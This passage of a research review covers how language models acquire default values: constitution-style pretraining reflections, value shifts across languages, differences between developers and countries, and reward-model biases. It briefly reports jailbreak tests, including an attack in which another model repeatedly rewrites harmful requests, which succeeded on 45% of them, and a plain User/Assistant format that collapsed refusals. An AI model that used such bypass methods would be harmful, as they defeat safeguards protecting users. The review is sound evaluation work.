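At the smaller size, the five versions ranked the 16 values in much the same order, so the change of priorities appeared only at the larger size. This is encouraging for the method, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger model is tiny by current standards. The number of parameters and the amount of text both increased, so it is unclear which mattered. At both sizes, midtraining did as well as starting early at making the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

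The results also depend heavily on post-training. When Minder and colleagues kept the users' requests but replaced the constitution-based replies with the original ones from public datasets, the first-token version lost most of its advantage on the risk dilemmas. Its advantage on the constitution scenarios depended less on the replies. The same language model wrote the reflections and the constitution-based replies, so they share a style as well as a set of values, and the experiment can't show which makes the persona bind.

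Before post-training, the first-token and plain versions scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution scenarios, a difference that could easily be chance, and they differed by less than three points on the risk dilemmas. These tests used plain text, which may not have triggered the marked persona. Either way, a developer who tested only the base model would have concluded that the reflections had done very little.

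Another experiment gives better evidence that the values came from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, then asked the model questions where that article applied. Across five articles, the first-token version still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. The plain version, which had never encountered the article, never cited it. The post-training examples can't have taught the model to cite an article they left out, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

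First-person writing also seems to matter. Smaller models trained with third-person reflections or plain summaries scored close to the plain version on the constitution scenarios. This result fits the persona account, in which commentary about a value is weaker evidence of the Assistant's character than the Assistant's own words. The evidence is modest, because the best small model scored only 37% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

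The early advantage was fairly durable. When the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, every version followed the constitution less well, but those with early reflections still followed it better than the others. Mixing in a few thousand of the original safety examples restored most of the loss. Nobody has yet tested whether the persona lasts through long reinforcement learning, during which the effect of Tice's documents faded in OpenAI's experiment.

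### Settled defaults and an open range

A small share of chosen text can make a model's default values easier to predict, at least in direction, on questions close to that text and when post-training supports it. To see why a small share can be enough, suppose that 0.05% of a corpus describes an AI facing a high-stakes choice, and that the AI behaves well in half of those texts. Adding examples of an AI behaving well in such choices, equal to 1% of the corpus, raises that share from 50% to about 98%.

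The same addition would have much less effect on a subject people write about constantly. If dilemmas about loyalty to friends filled 5% of the corpus, and the friend's wrongdoing was reported in 60% of them, an extra 1% that always favoured reporting would raise the figure only to 67%. A special marker largely avoids this problem. It appears nowhere else in pretraining, so all the text directly after it comes from the chosen persona.

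A persona can still leave some questions unanswered. Someone who had read Minder's constitution would expect the Assistant to tell the teacher to report the bullying, because the articles condemn favouritism and give children special protection. But the articles don't specify whether the teacher should speak to the friend first. The rest of the corpus and the post-training examples would have to settle that, so the corpus's breadth could still affect the advice.

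There is little reason to think the added text narrows the range of values a prompt can draw out. In the simple mixture model, giving 0.55% of the corpus to a new persona lengthens the prompt needed to draw out any other persona by about a two-hundredth of a sentence. The jailbreak tests also suggest that prompts could still draw out unwanted behaviour. The strongest attack, in which another model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, succeeded on 45% of requests on average across the five versions. When the researchers replaced the usual chat format with a plain exchange between "User" and "Assistant", resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every version, though the leanings on the value tests barely changed.

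These tests cover only harmful requests. None of the studies asked its models to argue sincerely for a religious tradition, or to advise the teacher as someone who puts friendship first. The added text could have made such viewpoints harder to elicit, particularly after post-training on hundreds of thousands of replies in a single voice, and these tests would not have measured the change.

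## Does a model express the same values in every language?

Few users ask a model to answer as a religious traditionalist or as someone who puts friendship first, but every user writes in some language, and that language is evidence about who they are. If a user asks the question about the bullying teacher in Turkish, a model may give different advice than it would in English. That would make the model less consistent, though its Turkish users might prefer the advice it gives in Turkish.

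### One set of values or several

The mixture account implies that a base model trained on many languages should express several sets of values. A few words of Turkish rule out almost everyone who writes only in English, so Turkish-language personas gain nearly all the weight before the dilemma appears. Suppose the teacher reports the bully in 70% of English-language texts and 40% of Turkish ones. An ideal base model would reproduce each rate in the corresponding language, and someone who had read both parts of the corpus could predict both rates.

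But models don't keep what they learn in each language entirely separate. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas about Chinese social values. In the activations for Chinese text, they found directions that separate choices in line with a value from choices against it. Adding these directions to a model's activations while it answered in five other languages also raised its support for the values. If a model pooled all its training data, with 20 times as much English as Turkish, the teacher would report the bully about 69% of the time in both languages.

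Post-training may also make a model's values more similar across languages. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) points out that developers do most post-training in English. An Assistant that has learned in English to recommend reporting may recommend it in Turkish too, whatever Turkish writers think.

### Why an answer might change with the language

Researchers usually ask a model survey questions, often from the World Values Survey, in several languages. If a model recommends reporting a bully in 80% of its English answers and 60% of its Turkish ones, the difference has three possible explanations, and many studies can't distinguish between them.

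The gap between English and Turkish may exist only because the model's answers are unstable. If rewording the English question can move the figure anywhere between 60% and 90%, we can't attribute the gap to Turkish. Checking this requires asking the question in many wordings in each language.

If the model has adapted to its users, its Turkish answers should be closer than its English ones to the answers that people in Turkey give. Even then, the adaptation may not suit a user who writes in Turkish but lives in Berlin or disagrees with most people in Turkey.

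A model's answers may also differ between languages because the translation changed the question. If the Turkish word used for "bullying" is closer to "teasing", staying silent looks more reasonable. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that translation errors were associated with lower accuracy on standard tests, even after allowing for flaws in the English originals. Questions about values have no answer key, so a translation error doesn't show up as a wrong answer and can be mistaken for a cultural difference. The best check is a second, independent translation.

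*Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma, 2024) reports an early experiment that gave GPT-3 a short personality questionnaire in several languages. On a seven-point scale, GPT-3's agreeableness averaged 6.1 in English and 3.2 in Spanish. The questionnaire measures each trait with a pair of opposite items, and GPT-3's scores on the two items differed by 1.6 points on average. The model also repeatedly switched to English when asked in Asian languages, and gave no usable answers in Russian. Much of the apparent difference in personality between languages may therefore have come from unstable answers or poor language skills.

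Researchers also disagree about whether a model should express the same values in every language. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts on several cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and uncertainty. GPT and DeepSeek models each differed significantly between the languages on two dimensions, but most other comparisons showed no significant difference. The paper treats the differences as normal and the lack of them as potentially concerning, because models may be expressing the same cultural values to everyone. Someone who wanted a model to be consistent across languages would be concerned about the differences instead.

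### How the neutral point works

Most of these studies compare a model with an outside scale, but *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured each model against its own writing. It tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages and on 14 topics, from democracy to public transport. Each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic is a cell.

For each combination of conditions, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A typical prompt asked for a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and "supporting" environmental policies. The neutral version replaced "supporting" with a word like "regarding". The models wrote about 74,000 passages in total.

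The researchers then used an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each cell, they trained a simple classifier to separate the ten passages for the position from the ten against it, then used it to score the neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The cell's neutral point is the average of these scores, put on a common scale and averaged over three embedding models. If a model's neutral Arabic passages on democracy read much like its Arabic arguments for democracy, the neutral point is high.

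This comes close to measuring default values, since the neutral prompt asks for no viewpoint. It also avoids imposing a Western political scale on every language. However, the neutral point depends on the two arguments. If a model argues weakly against democracy in one language, its neutral point in that language can shift even if its neutral passages have the same content as in other languages. In every language, the models tended to hedge more when arguing against a position.

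Human readers partly confirmed the measure. For single passages, their ratings correlated with the scores at only 0.31 to 0.37, while two English readers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. For averages over a whole topic, the correlation with the scores was 0.51 to 0.77. The neutral point is therefore much more trustworthy for averages than for a single text.

### Language, topic, model and wording

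Amayuelas and colleagues split the variance in the scores into variance within and between cells, much as the law of total variance splits it within and between personas. Each cell contains the ten neutral passages that one model wrote on one topic in one language. Differences among passages in the same cell account for 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% is systematic, meaning that it depends on the language, the topic or the model.

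| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts within a cell | 88.0% | not included |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |

Language accounted for about five times as much systematic variance as the choice of model, and almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. The gap was widest on democracy. Relative to the average for that topic, neutral passages leaned toward the case for democracy in Arabic (+0.71) and the case against it in Japanese (−0.96). The same two languages were almost level on renewable energy. No language was consistently more conservative or progressive, so a developer couldn't correct for the effect by shifting every Japanese answer a little in one direction.

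The 88% matters more for predicting a single answer. It comes from differences among the ten prompts in wording, type of text and aspect of the topic. Random sampling doesn't explain it, because the share hardly changed in five models when the researchers turned the randomness off. Prompt effects common to all the models explained at most 45% of the variation within cells, so two models often reacted differently to the same prompt. Knowing the language therefore helps to predict the average of many passages, but is little help in predicting the next one.

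The models' results varied across languages in similar ways. The average of ten models' results, by language and topic, correlated with the eleventh model's results at 0.61 on average, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. Someone who had tested ten of these models could have forecast well how the eleventh would vary across languages. Similarly, *GYROval* (2026) gave eleven models the same translated items and found that changing the language shifted their scores but barely changed their ranking.

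### Is the language pattern cultural?

To test whether the languages differ because each one's passages reflect its speakers' values, Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with World Values Survey answers on 11 topics. They found no significant correlation on any topic, but with only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

Other results also make a cultural explanation doubtful. Language explained only slightly more of the variance on value-laden topics than on technical ones (8.1% against 7.1%), and the difference was not significant, although the researchers had expected language to matter more on value-laden topics. One of the most consistent gaps was on public transport, which all 11 models favored more in Chinese than in Portuguese. The pairs of languages with the most similar patterns were Spanish and Russian, then German and Portuguese, then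 Hindi and Swahili, which are hard to explain by shared traditions.

Translation is a serious alternative explanation for shifts that the models share. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases once, and every model received the same translations. If the Greek for "regarding" sounds slightly approving, all 11 models could shift in the same direction without having learned anything about Greek values. An automated audit rated 89% of the 1,770 translated phrases as fully equivalent to the English. But most of the phrases that both of its methods flagged were one- or two-word expressions like "supporting" or "questioning", which set the stance of a passage.

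Replacing the stance word in neutral prompts with a synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that translation could explain the whole language effect only if a new translation mattered much more than a synonym does. That is reasonable, but a new translation would also change the topic words and sentence frames, which the synonym test did not change. Translation could explain a good part of the effect, and the shared pattern across models is not evidence against this.

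### A shift toward whom?

Studies that compare models' answers with survey answers can measure separately how far an answer moves and whether it moves in the right direction. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey, across 13 countries and seven languages.

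The experiment used four kinds of prompt. The simplest was the question in the local language. The other three also named the country. In one it was the user's home, in another the model had to answer as someone from there, and in the third the model had to predict how someone from there would answer. The table averages the results over the four models. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a positive number in the last column means the answer moved closer to what people in the survey said.

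| Prompt | Shift from the plain English answer | Movement toward the survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| User is from the country | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Model answers as if from the country | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Model forecasts someone's answer | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Changing only the language changed many answers but brought them no closer to local opinion. Some of these changes may be random variation. The study's 21,008 answers include only one for each combination of model, prompt, country and question, so they don't show how much an answer would vary if the model were asked again in the same language.

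Forecasting did better, but it closed only about 15% of the original gap. The gains were largest on religion and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose values differ noticeably from those of the English-speaking world. The gains were small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4 broadly predicted which countries are more religious, but it missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported. The models' forecasts seem to capture the broad contrasts between countries but little of the finer detail.

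This suggests that a model can partly express the values of other countries but doesn't default to them when the language changes. On the mixture account, a question in Hindi is weaker evidence for an Indian persona than a request to predict an Indian's answer. This makes sense for an Assistant that keeps most of its persona in every language, but it would be odd for a base model, which should treat Hindi text as very strong evidence for an Indian persona.

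### Evidence that language does help

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They used the survey's own translations, so the models read the questions in the same words as the human respondents. For ten countries where everyone had answered in a single language, they compared English prompts with prompts in that language. Using the local language brought the models' answers closer to the respondents' answers in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and type of prompt.

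The average score rose modestly, from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Keeping the prompt in English and telling the model to pretend to be from the country produced almost exactly the same gains. Combining that instruction with the change of language worked better than either alone.

The results may conflict with those of Wedgwood and colleagues because the models were given different tasks. Liu and colleagues asked for a percentage for every answer option, which is close to asking for a forecast of public opinion, while Wedgwood and colleagues had the model choose one answer. If a country splits evenly between yes and no, a single choice is half the scale away from the survey result, however well the model understands the country. An earlier study of Claude by Durmus and colleagues, which used the probabilities the model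 gave to its possible answers, also found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Asking in a country's language may therefore help a model describe what people there think without making it agree with them.

### Steady answers can still fit badly

A model can give the same answer every time and still be a poor match for the people it is asked to represent. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. They had it answer 24 survey questions as matched Saudi and American personas, in English and Arabic. Across 288,000 answers, its repeatability was 0.997, where 1 is perfect.

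The gap between JEV's Saudi and American personas was in roughly the right direction. In English, it covered 87% of the real difference between the countries along that direction, but in Arabic it covered only 62%. The drop came more from the language of the questions than from the language of the persona descriptions. Asking in Arabic made the personas less distinct, which is the opposite of what adaptation to Arabic speakers would suggest. In both languages, JEV also reversed the countries' positions on long-term orientation, which concerns how much people value planning and persistence. This error was repeatable, so instability can't explain it.

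The results from the dilemmas about Chinese social values support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues created 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese covering twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, and had language students proofread translations into five other languages. Four open models rated how closely the option that upheld each value matched what they would choose. The table shows their average scores out of 100 in four of the languages.

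| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| LLaMA-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the models supported Chinese social values most strongly in Chinese, as we would expect if models adapted to the values of a language's speakers. Qwen's models, which are stronger in Chinese, were the most consistent across languages, while LLaMA was notably weaker in Arabic.

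Mistral was the least consistent across languages. In one dilemma, a governor must decide whether to allow tourist resorts that could damage wildlife habitats. Mistral rated allowing the resorts, the option that represented freedom, at 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't typical. Human proofreading makes a translation error less likely. Poor Chinese skills are a plausible cause of the difference, since Mistral was trained mainly on English.

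These scores still can't show how well any model fits Chinese culture. The twelve values match the Chinese government's official list, and the dilemmas' topics come from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Ordinary Chinese speakers might not rate the approved options as highly as most of these models did.

### Advice in ordinary conversation

Surveys and dilemmas may miss adaptation that shows up in normal use. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on matters like health, business and education, with no cultural clues. Five small or medium-sized models answered them in six languages. They then translated the answers into English and had another model label each one with the culture it seemed to reflect. Most labels matched the culture associated with the answer's original language.

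Language alone can therefore change the cultural background a model assumes. This could be helpful, such as when a Hindi speaker gets advice that refers to Indian schools. But the judge may have relied on such details, and two answers that mention different schools can still give the teacher the same advice, to report the bully, so a difference in cultural context is only weak evidence of a difference in values.

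The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse than those in English. Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi to check that the judge wasn't biased against Hindi, and these still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. Some of what looks like adaptation may therefore come with worse advice.

### Language skill and cultural fit

If poor language skills cause some of these problems, more capable models might fit local values better. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked a model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their responses, rather than asking for its own opinion. They didn't tell the model which country they had in mind. Another model counted how many of the imagined people were in favour, and the researchers correlated these shares with real survey results.

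In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched local values more closely in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the relationship between language skill and fit to local values was positive and significant only in English, and it was negative in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help only up to a threshold, which the OpenAI models had already passed. This is hard to test with three models in each family, and all six are now old.

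Self-consistency, measured as the correlation between a model's results when asked about the same topics repeatedly, was a better predictor. Each increase of 0.1 in this correlation went with an increase of about 0.06 in cultural fit. Part of this relationship is mathematical, because noisy answers can't correlate strongly with anything. If two rounds of a model's answers correlate at 0.25, their correlation with a survey can't normally exceed 0.5, the square root of 0.25. A more consistent model may therefore score better without knowing more about Danes.

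Resampled human answers had a self-consistency of 0.66 to 0.84, and the models scored lower in every language. The models' best correlation with real values was about 0.4. A low score for cultural fit could mean that a model portrays a country's values inaccurately, or that it doesn't portray them consistently.

### Can pretraining explain the differences?

Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch partly because each is spoken mainly in one country, which helps separate two possible sources of a model's values. The model's answers in Danish should reflect Danish values if its values come from the pretraining text, but should look more American if they come from English post-training.

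Neither explanation fully fits the results. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. More pretraining text might explain why the models were closer to local values in Portuguese, but then they should also have been closer to local values in Dutch than in Danish, since Dutch has several times as many speakers. If post-training in English were the explanation, the models should have been closer to American values in all three languages.

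Almost every model in these studies had been through post-training, which alone can change how a model performs in different languages. Two of Jain and Chopra's models, Sarvam-m and Magistral, started from the same Mistral model and were then trained further by different developers. After that training, Sarvam-m gave better answers in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Someone who tested only the finished models might have attributed this difference to pretraining data, which the two models shared. The comparison concerns answer quality, but values could diverge in the same way.

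Jain and Chopra suspect that the link between language and culture depends on how much pretraining text about each culture exists in each language. As some support for this, Libovický cites a 2024 finding that the amount of digital text in a society's main language was related to how well GPT-4o reflected that society's values. But languages with little text on the web probably also get little attention in post-training, which could also explain the finding. Amayuelas and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of the language pattern they found either, because the developers haven't released the training data.

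Separating the causes requires training models from scratch. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 small models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and the others on English and one of eight further languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. The training recipe was otherwise the same, with no post-training. The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective. For instance, a model also trained on Chinese might associate a wedding dress more with red than with white.

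Adding a second language to the training data shifted the positions of English concepts more than changing an English-only model's random starting point usually does. This held in all 32 comparisons, including those where the two models shared no English training documents. The design can't rule out every other explanation, because a bilingual model must either train on less English than the model it is compared with or train for longer. But different languages sometimes moved the same concept in opposite directions, which the amount of training can't easily explain.

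This is the most direct evidence that the languages in a pretraining corpus affect one another, but it concerns word associations, and the models are too small to give sensible advice about a bully. If values behave the same way, adding Hindi text to a corpus could change the advice English speakers receive, and reading only the English text would no longer be enough to predict that advice.

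## Do models from different developers and countries hold different values?

Text in one language may affect a model's answers in another. Shared text could also make different developers' models alike, because most developers take much of their pretraining data from the same public web. If the overlap is large enough, someone who has tested one company's model could predict the default values of other companies' models.

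Suppose that two developers share 80% of their text, and that the teacher reports the bully in 60% of that shared text. The first developer adds text from a community where 30% would report, and the second adds text from one where 80% would. The teacher then reports the bully in 54% of the first corpus and 64% of the second, so a 50-point difference between the communities becomes a 10-point difference between the corpora. If post-training makes each Assistant settle on its more common answer, both will recommend reporting, and users won't see any difference.

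The corpora Ceron and colleagues studied had very similar political leanings, but they were mostly English. There is more reason to expect models built in China or India to differ, so they are a better test of whether values vary by country.

### Chinese models and American answers

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten models from Chinese companies with ten from American ones on two sets of questions. The first is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well each of 36 statements about care, equality, reward for merit, loyalty, authority and purity describes them. The second is 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, and in each language it answered as a Chinese person, as an American, and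 with no stated nationality. The researchers averaged 20 answers for each combination.

They then measured how closely each model's pattern of high and low ratings matched the patterns of individual Chinese and American respondents. The measure works like a correlation, so 1 is a perfect match. Every model they could score was closer to the Americans on both sets of questions. On the survey items, they estimated that this gap averaged about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, they detected no difference in the gap by a model's country of origin.

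The table shows how much closer a model came to respondents when its language, persona or developer matched their country.

| What matched the respondents' country | Moral questionnaire | Survey items |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Developer | 0.004 | 0.008 |

These effects are so small that a Chinese model answering the survey in Chinese, as a Chinese citizen, would still be roughly 0.2 closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones.

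Much of the gap comes from particular topics. Models and Americans rated care for others highest, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. Models and Americans also found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment harder to justify. A model can hold these views and still endorse patriotism and harmony, so the result doesn't contradict the strong support for official Chinese values that Xu and colleagues found in most of the models they tested.

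The survey items are better evidence than the moral questionnaire, which gives no clear set of Chinese values to compare models with. Even the average Chinese answers to the questionnaire were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese respondents' answers, probably because the Chinese respondents disagreed so much with one another. All 20 models' answers still leaned towards the Americans' far more strongly than that average did.

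Ignorance of China is unlikely to explain why Chinese developers' models don't seem to share its average values. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), American models did worse than Chinese ones on questions about traditional Chinese culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with countries' scores on several cultural dimensions. Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were the furthest from China, and two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, came closest to Iran, so a developer's nationality can be a poor guide to the values of both Chinese and American models.

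### Models built for India

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones. They used ten World Values Survey questions to place each model on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. When the researchers asked the questions in English without mentioning India, all six Indian models were further from India on the map than the United States is.

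One of them, Sarvam-M, came closer to India with some other prompts. But the Mistral model it was built from came even closer, so the extra Indian training doesn't explain the better fit.

Agarwal and colleagues also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three were close to neutral. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% said "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which is much more one-sided than American opinion. The model therefore fits India poorly partly because it exaggerates a single answer.

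The lean also appeared in ordinary writing. When 115 Indians wrote short essays, some with a model suggesting text, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for favourite foods and public figures were not Indian. It suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the prompt identified the user as Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions were still full of clichés.

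Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in pretraining. The study didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, since several of the Indian models started from Llama, Gemma or Mistral, and developers often trained them further on instructions machine-translated from English. Another of the models, Krutrim-2, still leaned towards American opinion even though an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch. Its corpus may have been mostly Western web text too, or post-training may have caused the lean.

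Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label text about culture, such as local customs, food, holidays or social norms, at each stage of training. Such content appeared in 65% of documents from a multilingual web corpus, but in only 12% of the instructions used to post-train Olmo 3, 18% of a popular set of preference data, and under 1% of a set of reasoning problems. Much of the later data is mathematics and code.

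Those figures suggest the shortage is worst in post-training. However, the researchers sampled 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each of the other languages, so 65% may be too high for a corpus dominated by English. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counted as cultural. A document about Diwali can teach a model about the festival without teaching it what Indians think about military rule.

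Even with plenty of Indian text, it would still be unclear which Indians a model should resemble. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 points on average, compared with 0.354 between countries. A model could match a country's average exactly and still represent few of its people. Telling models to answer as members of these groups improved the match, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones.

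### Political figures and real votes

There is strong evidence that models from different developers and countries answer questionnaires similarly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the policy questions that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer for voters, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. The models clustered left of the parliament's centre, and their country of origin didn't predict their position. Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did (92.3% vs. 88.6%).

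Barmettler then asked eight leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using a short official summary of each. This time the models disagreed sharply. Grok voted yes on three proposals and Mistral on eight, while the other models were close to an even split. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, so they seem to have opposed change in general. A model's questionnaire results did not predict which parties it sided with in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

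GPT-5.4 voted the same way as the public in 97.9% of the referendums, and Grok did in 60.4%. This comparison is hard to interpret because the prompt gave the date and title of each vote, so a model trained on the results could have repeated them. Still, someone who had seen only the questionnaire would have overestimated how much these models agree about actual decisions.

Models also express different values when they aren't asked for an opinion. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in whichever official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Models from Western companies were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Models from Arab countries were relatively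 negative about the same people, and Russian models favoured figures associated with traditional morality.

The clearest contrast was between Chinese models writing in Chinese and American models writing in English. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes the language as well as the developer, so it exaggerates the effect of the developer alone. Buyl and colleagues also found differences within countries. American models differed significantly over progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at international users.

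These results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues, whose survey items mostly concern private morality. A government that requires models to uphold socialist values will probably care more about how models describe dissidents than about whether their answers treat divorce as acceptable. Developers may therefore adjust their models' answers on politically sensitive subjects and leave the shared defaults learned from web text in place elsewhere. If so, models' answers should be most similar on subjects where no developer has tried to change them, but nobody has tested this directly.

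### The Artificial Hivemind

Another way to measure agreement is to compare what models write when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used an embedding model to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For the 25 models they describe in detail, answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

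Jiang and colleagues argued that these scores were high by comparing them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is far too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues had reported for answers from different models.

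Some of the effect survives, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, of which 20 to 32% did. The river metaphor also appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a usable set of human answers, so it is unknown whether models are more alike than people are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

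Even if the Hivemind were confirmed, it would be indirect evidence about values, because two models can choose the same metaphor and give the teacher opposite advice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly and includes a human comparison. As part of the Community Alignment project, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between responses to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The researchers had written some of these responses to express opposite ends of the two axes on Agarwal's map.

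In every country, people's choices spread across the whole map of values. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter, which contained only 41% of people's scores. The true share may be a little higher, because each person saw only 20 of the 60 requests. Chance therefore spreads human scores more widely than model scores, which average over all the relevant requests.

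The models agree on a narrow set of default answers, but they can produce a much wider range when asked. When the researchers drew four separate answers from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. When they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. Since these were chat models, the study can't show whether the defaults were already narrow before post-training.

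### What reward models inherit

A reward model is a program that scores replies. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. For the teacher's question, it might give 2.1 to "report it, but speak to your friend first" and 0.4 to "stay out of it". Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments to train an assistant. In principle, reward models trained on the same judgments should have the same values.

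The language model a reward model is built on can affect which values it favours. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used many variations of a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and compared the scores the reward models gave to different words. Those built on Llama favoured words about individual goals (agency), such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships (communion), such as "love" and "family". Earlier work had found the same contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

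The difference began in pretraining, as the Llama and Gemma base models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words. Among post-trained versions with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap tended to grow with model size. Both developers are American, so nationality can't explain the difference. Neither has released its pretraining corpus, so outsiders can't tell which documents caused it.

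Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and data. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap, and that amount didn't close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve part of the original language model and may have preserved its values too.

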